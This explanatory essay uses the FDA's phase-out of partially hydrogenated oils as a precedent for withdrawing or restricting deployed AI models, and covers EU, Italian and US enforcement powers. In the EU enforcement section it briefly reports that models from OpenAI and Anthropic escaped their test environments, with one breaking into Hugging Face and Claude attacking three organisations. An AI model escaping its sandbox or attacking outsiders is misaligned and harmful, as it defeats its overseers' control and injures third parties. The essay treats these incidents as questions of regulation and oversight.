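# The US withdrawal of trans fat as a precedent for withdrawing or restricting a deployed AI model

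## How trans fat lost its place in US food, and how AI models are supplied

Trans fat is a type of unsaturated fat that raises the risk of heart disease. Its main industrial source was partially hydrogenated oil (PHO), which manufacturers hardened by adding hydrogen. By 2015, PHOs had been in American margarine, pastry and frying fat for most of a century. In June of that year, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ruled that qualified experts no longer agreed that PHOs were safe to eat, and it gave food makers three years to stop using them.

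Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models can face a similar problem. After they release a model, people and companies come to rely on it, and some of its harms appear only later. Somebody then has to decide whether to withdraw, restrict or repair the model, how much evidence that decision requires, and how long users get to adapt. The FDA had to settle similar questions for PHOs, and did so in public and in writing.

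### What partial hydrogenation does

Vegetable oil is inconvenient for food manufacturers because it is liquid at room temperature and goes rancid. Both properties come from the double bonds in its fatty acids, the long carbon chains that make up most of the oil. A chain with double bonds is called "unsaturated" because it holds less hydrogen than it could. In natural vegetable oils, the hydrogen atoms at a double bond are nearly always on the same side of the chain, an arrangement called *cis*. A *cis* bond bends the chain, and bent chains pack loosely, which keeps the oil liquid. The oil goes rancid because oxygen reacts with the double bonds.

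The review *Molecular Approaches Reduce Saturates and Eliminate trans Fats in Food Oils* describes hydrogenation, in which a manufacturer heats oil with hydrogen gas and a nickel-based catalyst in a closed, oxygen-free vessel. Hydrogen attaches across the oil's double bonds and turns them into single ones. If the reaction runs to the end, it produces a fully hydrogenated oil, which is hard and contains almost no trans fat. Manufacturers usually stopped earlier, when some double bonds remained but many of those had flipped from *cis* to *trans*, with the hydrogen atoms on opposite sides. *Trans* chains are nearly straight, so they pack closely and the fat melts at a higher temperature. The fat also keeps its flavour longer.

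A factory could make anything from a lightly treated salad oil to a semi-solid margarine by choosing the pressure, temperature, catalyst and stopping point. The trans fat content varied with these choices. The FDA's *Tentative Determination Regarding Partially Hydrogenated Oils* (2013) put it at roughly 10 to 60 per cent of the oil, with an average of 25 to 45 per cent. Ordinary refined oils typically contain less than 2 per cent, formed unintentionally during high-temperature processing, and the fat in beef and milk contains around 3 per cent. In its 2015 order, the FDA separated partial from full hydrogenation by iodine value, a standard measure of how unsaturated a fat is. A hydrogenated oil with an iodine value above 4 counts as partially hydrogenated.

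Manufacturers produced the trans fat in partially hydrogenated oil (PHO) on purpose, for texture and shelf life. The same molecules that supplied those qualities harmed the heart, so manufacturers could not clean them out like a contaminant and keep the qualities they wanted.

In 1911, Procter & Gamble began selling Crisco, a shortening made by this process entirely from vegetable oil. The FDA dates widespread commercial use of the process to the 1940s. Partial hydrogenation gave frying and baking companies a stable fat at low cost, according to the clinical trial report *Consumption of High‐Oleic Soybean Oil Improves Lipid and Lipoprotein Profile in Humans*. For a time, the fat also seemed healthier than the alternative. *Palm Oil on the Edge*, a review of palm oil and its uses, says that hydrogenated vegetable oils replaced animal fats after scientists had linked saturated animal fat to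 heart disease.

By 2013 many companies had already reformulated their products, but the FDA still found PHOs in biscuits, microwave popcorn, frozen pizza, frozen pies and shortening. Shoppers had little or no choice of ready-to-use frosting or stick margarine with less trans fat. The agency estimated that practically everyone in the country aged two or over ate at least one processed food in which it had identified PHOs.

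### How an ingredient enters US food without approval

Food makers did not need the FDA's permission for most of these uses, because of an exception in the Food Additives Amendment, which Congress passed in 1958. The amendment defines a food additive, broadly, as any substance whose intended use makes it part of a food. An additive is legally unsafe unless the FDA has approved its use, and a food that contains an unapproved additive is "adulterated" and can be seized. But a substance that is generally recognised as safe (GRAS) for a given use is not a food additive for that use, so it needs no approval.

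The opening has conditions. The recognition must come from experts with the training and experience to judge safety, and "safe" means that competent scientists are reasonably certain the substance does no harm in its intended use. For a new substance, the experts' view has to rest on scientific procedures. For one that was in food before 1 January 1958, long experience of common use can serve instead. The status can also lapse. As the FDA put it in 2013, a history of use before 1958 is not enough once new evidence has broken the consensus. (What counts as a broken consensus became the main legal dispute over PHOs.)

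The statute leaves room for the manufacturer to decide whether a use meets these conditions. The company reviews the evidence and the experts' opinions, concludes that the use is GRAS, and starts selling. Lawyers call this self-determination. The company doesn't have to tell the FDA, though the agency has run a voluntary notification programme since the late 1990s. As a result, nobody has a complete list of the substances used in American food on this basis.

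That arrangement is still in force in December 2026, but it may soon change. In August the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, announced a proposed rule that would require manufacturers to notify the FDA of their GRAS conclusions. The public can comment until 9 December. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *FDA Publishes Proposed Rule to Mandate GRAS Notification* (2026) explains that a company could keep selling a substance before filing the notice and during the FDA's review, and that failure to notify would carry no new penalty of its own. For uses already on the market, a company could at first file a short submission without its safety analysis. The FDA would see what is in use but would not gain the power to block a substance before sale.

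### Why "delisting" is a loose word for what happened

The FDA's regulations did not list the two most common PHOs, made from soybean and cottonseed oil, as either GRAS substances or approved additives, so the 2015 order had no listing to remove for them. Industry treated these oils as GRAS because companies had used them before 1958, and it treated partially hydrogenated coconut and palm oils the same way.

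The FDA had officially affirmed two PHOs as GRAS. It affirmed partially hydrogenated low-erucic rapeseed oil (a form of canola) in 1985, based on published safety studies, and partially hydrogenated menhaden oil, from a small oily fish, in 1989. According to the Federal Register text of the 2015 order, the FDA affirmed the menhaden oil because it was chemically and biologically comparable to the partially hydrogenated corn and soybean oils already in common use. The agency had never listed those more widely used oils. By 2015, food makers hardly used either of the two affirmed oils.

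The claim that the common PHOs were "never listed" needs one qualification, because the government had approved some uses before 1958, which the FDA at first missed. In 2013 the agency wrote that it knew of no explicit government approval for PHOs from before 1958, and that none of its food standards (the official recipes that define products such as mayonnaise) explicitly referred to them. Companies and trade groups then sent in historical evidence, and the FDA later accepted in the Federal Register (2023) that such approvals, known as prior sanctions, existed for margarine, shortening, and bread, rolls and buns. A 1941 standard for margarine, for example, had allowed hydrogenated fats, and a 1945 Department of Agriculture publication described margarine as partially hydrogenated. The official standards for peanut butter (since 1968) and canned tuna (since 1990) also named PHOs as optional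 ingredients. Those two came after 1958 and gave no exemption from the additive rules, but they contradict the FDA's 2013 statement that none of its food standards referred to PHOs.

In 2015 the FDA declared that PHOs were not GRAS for any use in human food. Under the general rule of 1958, this made a PHO an unapproved food additive, and a company that wanted to keep using one could petition for approval and supply the data. The FDA left the affirmed oils and any prior sanctions for later. The literal delisting came last, when the agency deleted words from its regulations. It attracted little attention, and the agency received no significant adverse comment on it (FDA, 2023).

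The main dates, from the Federal Register notices and the FDA's *Final Determination Regarding Partially Hydrogenated Oils (Removing Trans Fat)* page, run as follows.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 1999 | FDA proposes trans fat labelling |
| July 2003 | Final labelling rule |
| January 2006 | Labelling rule in force |
| November 2013 | Tentative finding that PHOs are not GRAS |
| June 2015 | Final order |
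| 18 June 2018 | Main compliance date |
| 1 January 2021 | Last extended compliance date |
| 22 December 2023 | Leftover regulations removed |

Twenty-four years separate the first row from the last. For most of that time the product was lawful and on sale.

### How an AI model reaches its users

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is a set of files containing billions of numbers called weights, which training has adjusted until the model produces useful text. To answer a request, software loads the weights onto specialised chips and calculates the reply one short piece of text at a time. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so they stay the same after release unless the developer replaces the model.

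Most developers of the strongest models do not release the weights. They keep the files on their own servers or on those of a contracted cloud company, and customers send text to the model and get text back. Some customers use an app such as ChatGPT. Others use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the developer's model, usually for a fee based on the amount of text.

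The API makes a model something like an ingredient. A hospital's note-taking tool, a bank's customer-service assistant and a programmer's code editor may all run on one model, and their users may never learn its name. A decision about the model affects all of these products at once, much as a decision about soybean oil affected frosting, popcorn and pizza. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out that employers and insurers buy AI systems and apply them to people who had no say in the purchase.

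A model's name identifies it less reliably than an oil's name does. Developers often sell a model both under a general name and as dated snapshots, which are fixed versions. OpenAI's API, for instance, has offered "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" as a snapshot, while "gpt-4o" was a pointer that the company could move to a newer version. Customers who need steady behaviour ask for the snapshot, because those who use the general name may get a different model without having changed anything themselves.

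The weights are also only one part of the system people use. Developers add standing instructions, which the model receives with each request. Many also run safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those classified as dangerous. They also set rules about who may have an account and what it may be used for. A developer can change any of these without changing the weights, and so make a model more or less cautious in an afternoon, under the same name. By contrast, once a biscuit was on the shelf, its manufacturer could not alter the PHO in it or choose which shoppers could buy it.

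The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's files, and anyone with suitable hardware can download them, run them and train them further. The new operator can leave out the developer's safety classifiers, which are separate programs. The developer can take down its own download page, but copies on other people's machines keep working and are not used up. Food is easier to withdraw in this respect, because people eat the old stock or shops throw it away, and little is left after a year or two.

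AI models and food ingredients are most alike in how they reach the market. The AI Now Institute wrote that many AI systems in the United States go into commercial use without first undergoing any standardised evaluation, and that regulators tend to step in after harm has occurred. The developer judges that its model is ready, just as the food maker judges that its ingredient is GRAS. But the food maker's judgement must meet a legal standard, which is consensus among qualified experts, and the FDA could later find that an ingredient no longer met it. It is much less clear what standard a regulator would have to show that a model no longer met.

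### The "FDA for AI" and the precedent it leaves out

Earlier comparisons between AI rules and the FDA have mostly focused on its approval of drugs before sale. This approach is appealing because a drug company must prove that its product is safe and effective before marketing it, and the agency has the most power over the company while the company needs its approval. The AI Now Institute compared the two function by function and found that the FDA's powers drop markedly once a drug is on the market. It also noted that a drug is a fixed object, while many AI systems keep changing.

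Two of its other findings suggest that the FDA's approach to drugs would not transfer easily to AI. The FDA's power over drugs depends on a clearly defined step, marketing the drug, and the AI Now Institute could find no equivalent step for AI. If building a system for internal use counted as entering the market, Walmart would be an AI company. A general-purpose model is also hard to test for safety and effectiveness in advance, because nobody knows all the ways customers will use it. The institute suggested looking to financial regulation for ways to oversee general-purpose models.

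The FDA's regulation of food offers another precedent. Partially hydrogenated oils (PHOs) were a general-purpose material with thousands of uses, far up the supply chain from the consumer, and most came into use without needing approval first. The FDA removed them after they were already on sale, the stage at which its powers over drugs are weakest. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of this case with AI models. The comparison may well fail in places, since trans fat had one well-measured harm and a model may have several that are hard to measure. How much can a developer or government learn from the removal of PHOs when deciding whether to withdraw or restrict an AI model whose harms have appeared after release?

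## Withdrawal, recall, restriction and correction, and who can order them

A company that is said to have "pulled" a product may have done any of several things. Withdrawal ends the supply of an ingredient, or all access to a model. A suspension is a withdrawal meant to last only until someone fixes a fault or settles a question. A restriction keeps the product available but limits who may use it, for what, or how much. Correction in place changes a model or its safeguards while customers keep using it under the same name. Recall extends to what customers already have. A company that withdraws a frozen pizza stops shipping it, and in a recall it also asks for the pizza back.

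The FDA's 2015 order on partially hydrogenated oils (PHOs) was a withdrawal. The agency's regulations gave it three alternatives.

### The four outcomes open to the FDA

The FDA first adopted a procedure for ingredients that lose their status as generally recognised as safe (GRAS) in 1972, some forty years before applying it to PHOs. The current version is *§ 170.38 Determination of food additive status* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The agency can start the process itself, or any interested person can petition it to do so. The agency then publishes a proposal that names the substance, its known uses and the reasons for doubt, puts its data on public file, and takes comments for 60 days. For PHOs, it extended the comment period by two months. It received more than 6,000 comments, over 4,500 of them form letters, according to the Federal Register text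 of the final order.

If the FDA still concludes that the substance is a food additive, it has four options. It can issue a regulation that permits the additive and sets the conditions of use. It can issue an interim regulation that lets food makers keep using the substance for a limited time while scientists study an open question. It can require food makers to stop using it. Or it can combine these options, for instance by permitting small amounts in one kind of food and ending every other use.

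An interim regulation allows a food additive under suspicion to stay in use while it is studied, but the conditions in the eCFR's *§ 180.1 General* are narrow. New information must have raised a substantial question about the substance, yet the FDA must still be reasonably certain that it is harmless and that further use during the studies will not hurt anyone. Within 60 days of the regulation taking effect, someone must satisfy the FDA that adequate studies are under way, unless the agency runs them itself. Progress reports are due every January and July. If the studies stall or early results point to a hazard, the FDA revokes the regulation, effective the day it publishes the notice. When the studies end, the agency must either approve the additive or remove it from the food supply.

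The FDA cannot grant interim permission once the new evidence is conclusive or harm is reasonably likely. PHOs were well past that point. By 2013 the FDA was relying on controlled feeding trials, long-term population studies and the opinions of several expert panels. An AI regulator with the same rule could rarely grant interim permission, because the developer of a general-purpose model can seldom be reasonably certain that the model is harmless, even on the day of release.

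The FDA chose to discontinue every use of PHOs in human food. Some commenters wanted a milder measure. They agreed that Americans should eat less trans fat but disputed the FDA's finding on GRAS status. Companies could still petition for approval of specific uses. The Grocery Manufacturers Association, a trade group, petitioned to allow small amounts of PHO in a few uses, such as coatings that stop baked goods from sticking to the pan. The FDA denied the petition in May 2018, a month before the main compliance date.

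The petition route also meant that the agency did not have to examine thousands of uses to decide which to exempt, because a company that wanted an exception had to identify the use and supply the evidence. The same arrangement would suit a general-purpose model, whose uses nobody can list in full. A hospital that depended on a withdrawn model, for example, could present its own evidence for continuing to use it.

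The order was not a recall, since the FDA did not ask anyone to return food they had already bought. In 2011, Congress gave the agency a separate power to order recalls of adulterated or wrongly labelled food that is reasonably likely to cause serious illness or death. A packet of biscuits containing trans fat would be unlikely to meet that test, because trans fat does its damage over years of eating.

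### What a developer can do on its own

A developer that runs a model on its own servers has more options than the FDA had, and can use them without an order from anyone. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out five kinds of action for dangerous behaviour or misuse discovered after release. The paper was written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and takes much of its approach from cybersecurity incident response. The last column of the table below adds the nearest equivalent for a food ingredient.

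| Kind of correction | Example | Nearest equivalent in food |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restriction | Blocking particular users or groups | None in practice |
| Access frequency limit | Capping the number of outputs per hour | A maximum amount per serving |
| Capability or feature restriction | Filtering outputs, or shortening the text a model can consider at once | Changing the ingredient itself |
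| Use-case restriction | Prohibiting high-stakes applications | Approval for set uses only |
| Shutdown | Removing the model from the market, or destroying it | Discontinuation |

Developers can combine these, and O'Brien and colleagues gave an invented example. After a long period of safe use, a company raises the hourly limit on customers' requests. The higher limit finally lets some customers' agents, programs in which a model carries out long tasks by itself, work well. Then journalists discover that a political group is using such agents to destabilise a small country, and other agents turn out to be stealing trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit, except for customers such as emergency services that it had listed in advance. It warns everyone else, spends several months identifying the culprits, and then lifts the limit, without ever withdrawing the model.

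O'Brien and colleagues advised developers to decide in advance what would trigger the restriction or withdrawal of a model and who has the authority to order it. They also recommended contracts that warn customers of possible restrictions, and fallback systems for customers who cannot do without the service. Without this preparation, so many products may depend on a model that even a brief shutdown does serious harm.

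O'Brien and colleagues also recognised that developers have reasons to hesitate. A company that restricts its model may lose revenue, damage its reputation and face lawsuits, while a less careful competitor keeps selling. These risks are the main argument for giving somebody outside the company the power to order a correction. They left out open-weight models, on which a developer cannot enforce most of these restrictions.

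Nearly all of the five kinds limit access to the model. The framework includes repairing the model only as part of the follow-up to an incident. Later lists give repair a larger role. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, names safeguards against AI-generated sexual images that include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, as well as filters and usage restrictions. An update can replace a withdrawal only if the developer can fix the fault. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models (2025) also moved the decision earlier. Developers that sign it undertake to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if they judge its risks unacceptable, even if no incident has occurred.

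### What EU law means by withdrawal and recall

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines withdrawal and recall more narrowly than everyday speech does. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. It defines recall as any measure that aims to bring a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. According to the updated text at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, the 2026 amendments changed neither definition.

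Withdrawal and recall are nearly the same for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. When the developer closes its application programming interface (API), new customers cannot sign up, and existing customers' products lose the model at the same moment. The difference is large for an open-weight model, because the developer can withdraw it by taking down the download page but cannot recall copies already downloaded.

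Both definitions refer only to AI systems, not to models. In the Act, a model is the trained component, and a system is the product that people use. For example, ChatGPT is a system that runs on OpenAI's GPT models. Different authorities have power over systems and models.

The duty to act on an AI system falls first on its provider, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 20* page covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. A provider that has reason to think such a system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and tell its distributors. If the system also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes at once.

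This duty has not started yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation of July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

The European Commission's *Article 79* page also sets out a procedure for national authorities. If an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk, it must evaluate the system. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not do enough, the authority can restrict or remove the system in its own country. It then notifies the other member states and the Commission, the EU's executive, and the measure counts as justified if none of them objects within three months.

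Under Article 79, a risk is enough to open an evaluation, but the authority must find a breach before it can order a withdrawal. A separate article covers high-risk systems that are dangerous despite following all the rules. Most of the high-risk rules have been postponed, so until the end of 2027 a system can breach little apart from the transparency rules and the Act's outright bans.

One of those bans is new. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not offer systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for that purpose and systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images because the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A company can therefore keep a general image generator on sale by correcting it, and a withdrawal order becomes likely only if it fails to do so. Help Net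 Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes an earlier case of this kind, in which the Commission opened an investigation into X, the social media platform, in January 2026 after manipulated sexual images from its Grok tool appeared there. The Commission had to use a different law, the Digital Services Act.

The Digital Omnibus also gave the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for systems that belong to very large platforms and search engines. The AI Office therefore oversees ChatGPT, while national authorities still oversee a bank's assistant that runs on another company's model. The AI Office can order a system's withdrawal or recall, but it must first notify the authority in each country concerned. It must also send the company its preliminary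 findings before it formally declares a breach. If the company offers to fix the problem, the office can make that promise binding and close the case. A company that defies an order to correct its system faces daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover.

### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

An order against a single chatbot would leave the underlying model in every other product that uses it. The European Commission has a separate power over the model itself, set out on its *Article 93* page and left unchanged by the Digital Omnibus. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider comply with its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover.

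The threshold for using the power is unclear. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after evaluating the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, broadly one that could affect the whole EU market or society at large. Withdrawal is much harsher, yet the article requires only that it be necessary and appropriate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats withdrawal as the most extreme response to a breach of the rules or a serious systemic risk, which is a sensible reading. But the Act does not rank the measures by severity, and a developer in a dispute would probably contest that reading. The FDA, by contrast, had a legal definition of "safe" to apply to PHOs.

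The Commission may begin with what the Act calls a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers adequate measures against a systemic risk during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Like the procedure for AI systems, this one favours correction over withdrawal.

The power became usable only recently. In July 2026 the Commission adopted rules for its proceedings, including how officials will gain access to models through APIs, according to a summary by the law firm Sorainen. Enforcement could begin on 2 August, according to another law firm, WSGR, in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*,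 dates the first letters to 1 September and reports more than 30 recipients.

On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) observed in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in public over specific incidents.

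It has not ordered one since. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information and was still assessing their answers. Formal investigations could open in December or January into incidents from the summer, in which both companies' models got out of their test environments. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations.

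Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers such escapes. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks. This doubt doesn't apply to models already on the market, so the Commission's legal position is strongest for the models that a withdrawal order would concern.

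Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has gone further than the Commission, and did so before the AI Act existed. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI could not run ChatGPT in Italy without processing users' data, so it blocked the service there.

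In April the authority listed its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI published fuller information, gave people a way to object to the use of their data in training, and added an age check. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. The service was suspended for Italian users for about four weeks, which amounted to a restriction by location for the service as a whole. The authority had acted under privacy law, and OpenAI was able to restore the service by changing its notices, forms and sign-up page, without having to replace the model.

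### Powers in the United States, and proposals for new ones

At the end of 2026, no US federal statute authorizes an agency to order a developer to recall an AI model because it is dangerous. Export controls can keep a technology from foreign users, and some states require developers to report serious incidents, but neither provides a general power to order a model withdrawn.

The nearest thing to an ordered withdrawal of an AI model comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, which has made companies delete models in several settlements. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about its use of facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures.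 In 2022 the FTC settled with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. The FTC alleged that the app had collected children's data without their parents' consent, and WW agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from that data.

In both cases the FTC objected to how the companies had obtained or kept the data, not to any danger from the models, and deletion stopped the companies from profiting from it. The agency's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was closer to a case about safety. Rite Aid had used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that the system had wrongly flagged customers, whom staff then followed, searched or accused. In the terms of this comparison, the settlement combined a use-case restriction with a shutdown. It barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years and required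 it to delete the images it had collected and any models derived from them.

Deletion is harsher than withdrawal, because a company can put a withdrawn model back on sale but would have to retrain a deleted one. All three cases involved narrow systems that served one company's purposes. Deleting a large general-purpose model would disrupt thousands of other companies that had done nothing wrong, so a court would probably want a strong reason to order it.

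CBS News reported in October 2026, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the FTC was investigating both companies for possible consumer protection violations. The agency is relying on its existing authority over unfair or deceptive practices, and may soon have to consider how far that authority reaches. A practice counts as unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. A sufficiently harmful model might meet that test, but the FTC would have to show injury to consumers, which is awkward when the main victims are outsiders, such as a company hacked by someone else's AI agent.

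The White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor may well find a fault in a deployed model, but the company would still decide what to do about it.

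Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September that would create an AI Safety Board within the Department of Commerce, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. Daily penalties can push a company to withdraw a product without a formal order if keeping it on sale is itself a violation. But the maximum penalty for one violation, about $91 million over a year, is small for the largest developers.

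Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and a government power to block risky training. Unlike the FDA's order on PHOs, this power would stop a model before anyone had come to depend on it. That would avoid most of the disruption of a withdrawal, but it would not help with a model whose harms appear only after release.

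David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December 2026 in *AI leaders beg*. The phrase usually means that established companies have shaped rules to suit themselves. A power to withdraw models could be abused in the same way. Under a procedure like the FDA's, where any interested person can file a petition, a developer could ask the government to remove a competitor's product. As a safeguard, the FDA must publish its evidence and hear objections before it decides. For PHOs, this process took nineteen months from the tentative finding to the final order.

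## Harm found late: how evidence builds up against an ingredient and against a model

Scientists took far longer to find the harm in partially hydrogenated oils (PHOs) than the FDA then took to rule on it. Crisco went on sale in 1911, but the trial that turned expert opinion against trans fat was not published until 1990. By then, most Americans had been eating trans fat all their lives.

A late-discovered harm is one that a product can already cause when it goes on sale, but that people recognise only after they have come to depend on the product. Some harms are found late because the damage takes years to appear, some because the same illness has many other causes and nobody can tell which cases the product caused, and some because nobody has looked. The reason for the delay determines what would shorten it. If the damage is slow, researchers need an early sign that they can measure well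 before the damage appears. If other causes hide the harm, they need large numbers of people and a fair comparison. If nobody has looked, they need only do the study.

### Why trans fat escaped notice for so long

Trans fat caused harm slowly, and it was hidden and little studied. Heart disease develops over decades, and *Margarine intake and subsequent coronary heart disease in men* (1997) illustrates the delay. In the late 1960s, researchers asked 832 middle-aged men from Framingham, Massachusetts, what they had eaten in a single day, and followed them for 21 years. In the first ten years, the men who ate more margarine had no more heart disease than the others. Over the next eleven years, the risk rose by about 10 per cent for each extra teaspoon of margarine a day.

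Heart disease was so common that the cases caused by trans fat did not stand out. American adults had about 915,000 new and recurrent cases a year, according to the FDA's order in the Federal Register. A cardiologist could not tell from one patient whether margarine, smoking or family history was to blame.

The Institute of Food Technologists' *translating nutrition innovation into practice* says that while shortening and margarine were growing fast, no published clinical study in humans challenged the belief that trans fat had no harmful effect on blood fats. That is slightly too strong, since researchers had tested hydrogenated fat on people by 1961. But official opinion was relaxed. The Danish Nutrition Council's report *The influence of trans fatty acids on health* (1995) says that British and American reviews published between 1984 and 1989 had "more or less acquitted" trans fat.

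The lack of research probably caused the longest delay. Heart disease develops slowly, but blood cholesterol, an early sign of it, responds to a change of diet within weeks. Researchers could therefore have run the decisive kind of trial many years before 1990.

### The trials on cholesterol

Ronald Mensink and Martijn Katan, of the Agricultural University in Wageningen in the Netherlands, ran that trial with 59 volunteers. Each person ate three diets in random order, each for three weeks. About a tenth of the calories came from trans fat in one diet, saturated fat in another, and oleic acid, the main fat in olive oil, in the third. Because everyone ate all three, the researchers could compare each volunteer's results across the diets.

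The study measured two kinds of cholesterol. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol builds up in artery walls, while high levels of high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol are associated with a lower risk of heart disease. Compared with oleic acid, trans fat raised LDL by 0.37 millimoles per litre and lowered HDL by 0.17. Saturated fat raised LDL somewhat more but did not change HDL. Older studies had often made trans fat look less harmful than it was because they measured only total cholesterol, in which a rise in LDL and a fall in HDL partly cancel out.

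The International Food Information Council, an industry group quoted in the Bangor Daily News, reasonably objected that this was one short study of people eating "extremely high levels" of trans fat. The dose was about five times what the average American adult ate. Edward Emken, a chemist at the US Department of Agriculture, wanted the trial repeated at lower doses, though he also thought the result should not be taken lightly.

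*Effect of Animal and Industrial Trans Fatty Acids on HDL and LDL*, a review of the feeding trials, compares them by how much trans fat changed the ratio of LDL to HDL. In the 1990 trial, trans fat made up 10.9 per cent of calories and the ratio rose by 0.55. In 1994, Judd and colleagues gave 58 people two lower doses, and the ratio rose by 0.26 at 5.7 per cent and by 0.18 at 3.0 per cent. In a 1999 trial by Lichtenstein and colleagues, it rose by 0.03 at only 0.4 per cent. The results varied a good deal (one trial at 7.6 per cent found a rise of just 0.08), but smaller doses generally had smaller effects, and none of these trials found a harmless dose.

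The 1994 trial, *Dietary trans fatty acids*, also shows why agreement took time. HDL did not change at the moderate dose and fell by only 2.8 per cent at the high dose. Another review from that decade, *Trans fatty acids and coronary heart disease risk*, still called the evidence on heart disease "equivocal" and the clinical data on HDL limited and conflicting.

### The studies of heart disease itself

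A three-week trial is too short to measure an effect on heart attacks, so researchers used cohort studies, in which they record what a large group of people eat and then track who falls ill. *Intake of trans fatty acids and risk of coronary heart disease* (1993) used data from the Nurses' Health Study, a long-running survey of American nurses, on 85,095 women who in 1980 had no diagnosed heart disease, stroke, diabetes or high cholesterol. Over the next eight years, 431 of them had a heart attack or died of heart disease. The fifth of the women who ate the most trans fat had 1.5 times the risk of the fifth who ate the least (95 per cent confidence interval 1.12 to 2.00).

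People who eat a lot of margarine may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers adjusted for the established risk factors and for other parts of the diet. The result hardly changed. Some women might also have switched from butter to margarine because they were worried about their hearts, which would link margarine to heart disease that was already developing. The researchers therefore looked separately at the 69,181 women whose margarine intake had been steady for ten years, and the association was stronger, at 1.67.

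*Dietary fat intake and risk of coronary heart disease in women* (2005) reported on the same project after 20 years and 1,766 cases, and again found that trans fat was associated with higher risk. By then other groups had followed their own cohorts, and researchers could pool the results. In the pooled estimate that the FDA used, based on almost 5,000 cases of heart disease among almost 140,000 people, risk was 23 per cent higher for every 2 per cent of calories eaten as trans fat instead of carbohydrate. An earlier pooled estimate, quoted in *A Prospective Study of Trans Fatty Acids in Erythrocytes*, gave the same figure, with a confidence interval of 11 to 37 per cent. In the FDA's 2003 estimate, the average adult got 2 per cent of calories from the trans fat in PHOs.

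In 2002 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, reviewed the evidence and found that trans fat had no known health benefit and that any increase in intake raised the risk of heart disease. It therefore declined to set a safe upper limit and advised people to eat as little as they could while keeping an adequate diet.

### Why the two kinds of study were convincing together

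Each kind of study had an obvious weakness that the other lacked. The feeding trials were short and measured only blood fats, but because participants ate the diets in random order, smoking or poverty could not explain the results. The cohort studies could not rule out such explanations entirely, but they ran for years and counted actual heart attacks. To dismiss all the evidence, a critic needed one error to explain the trials and a different one to explain the cohort studies, and both errors had to bias the results in the same direction.

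A third body of evidence, research on cholesterol, linked the first two. It had already established that raising LDL causes heart disease, so the FDA could treat LDL as a validated surrogate, a measurement that can stand in for the disease in a trial. The FDA did not treat HDL the same way, because drugs that raised HDL had not been shown to prevent heart disease.

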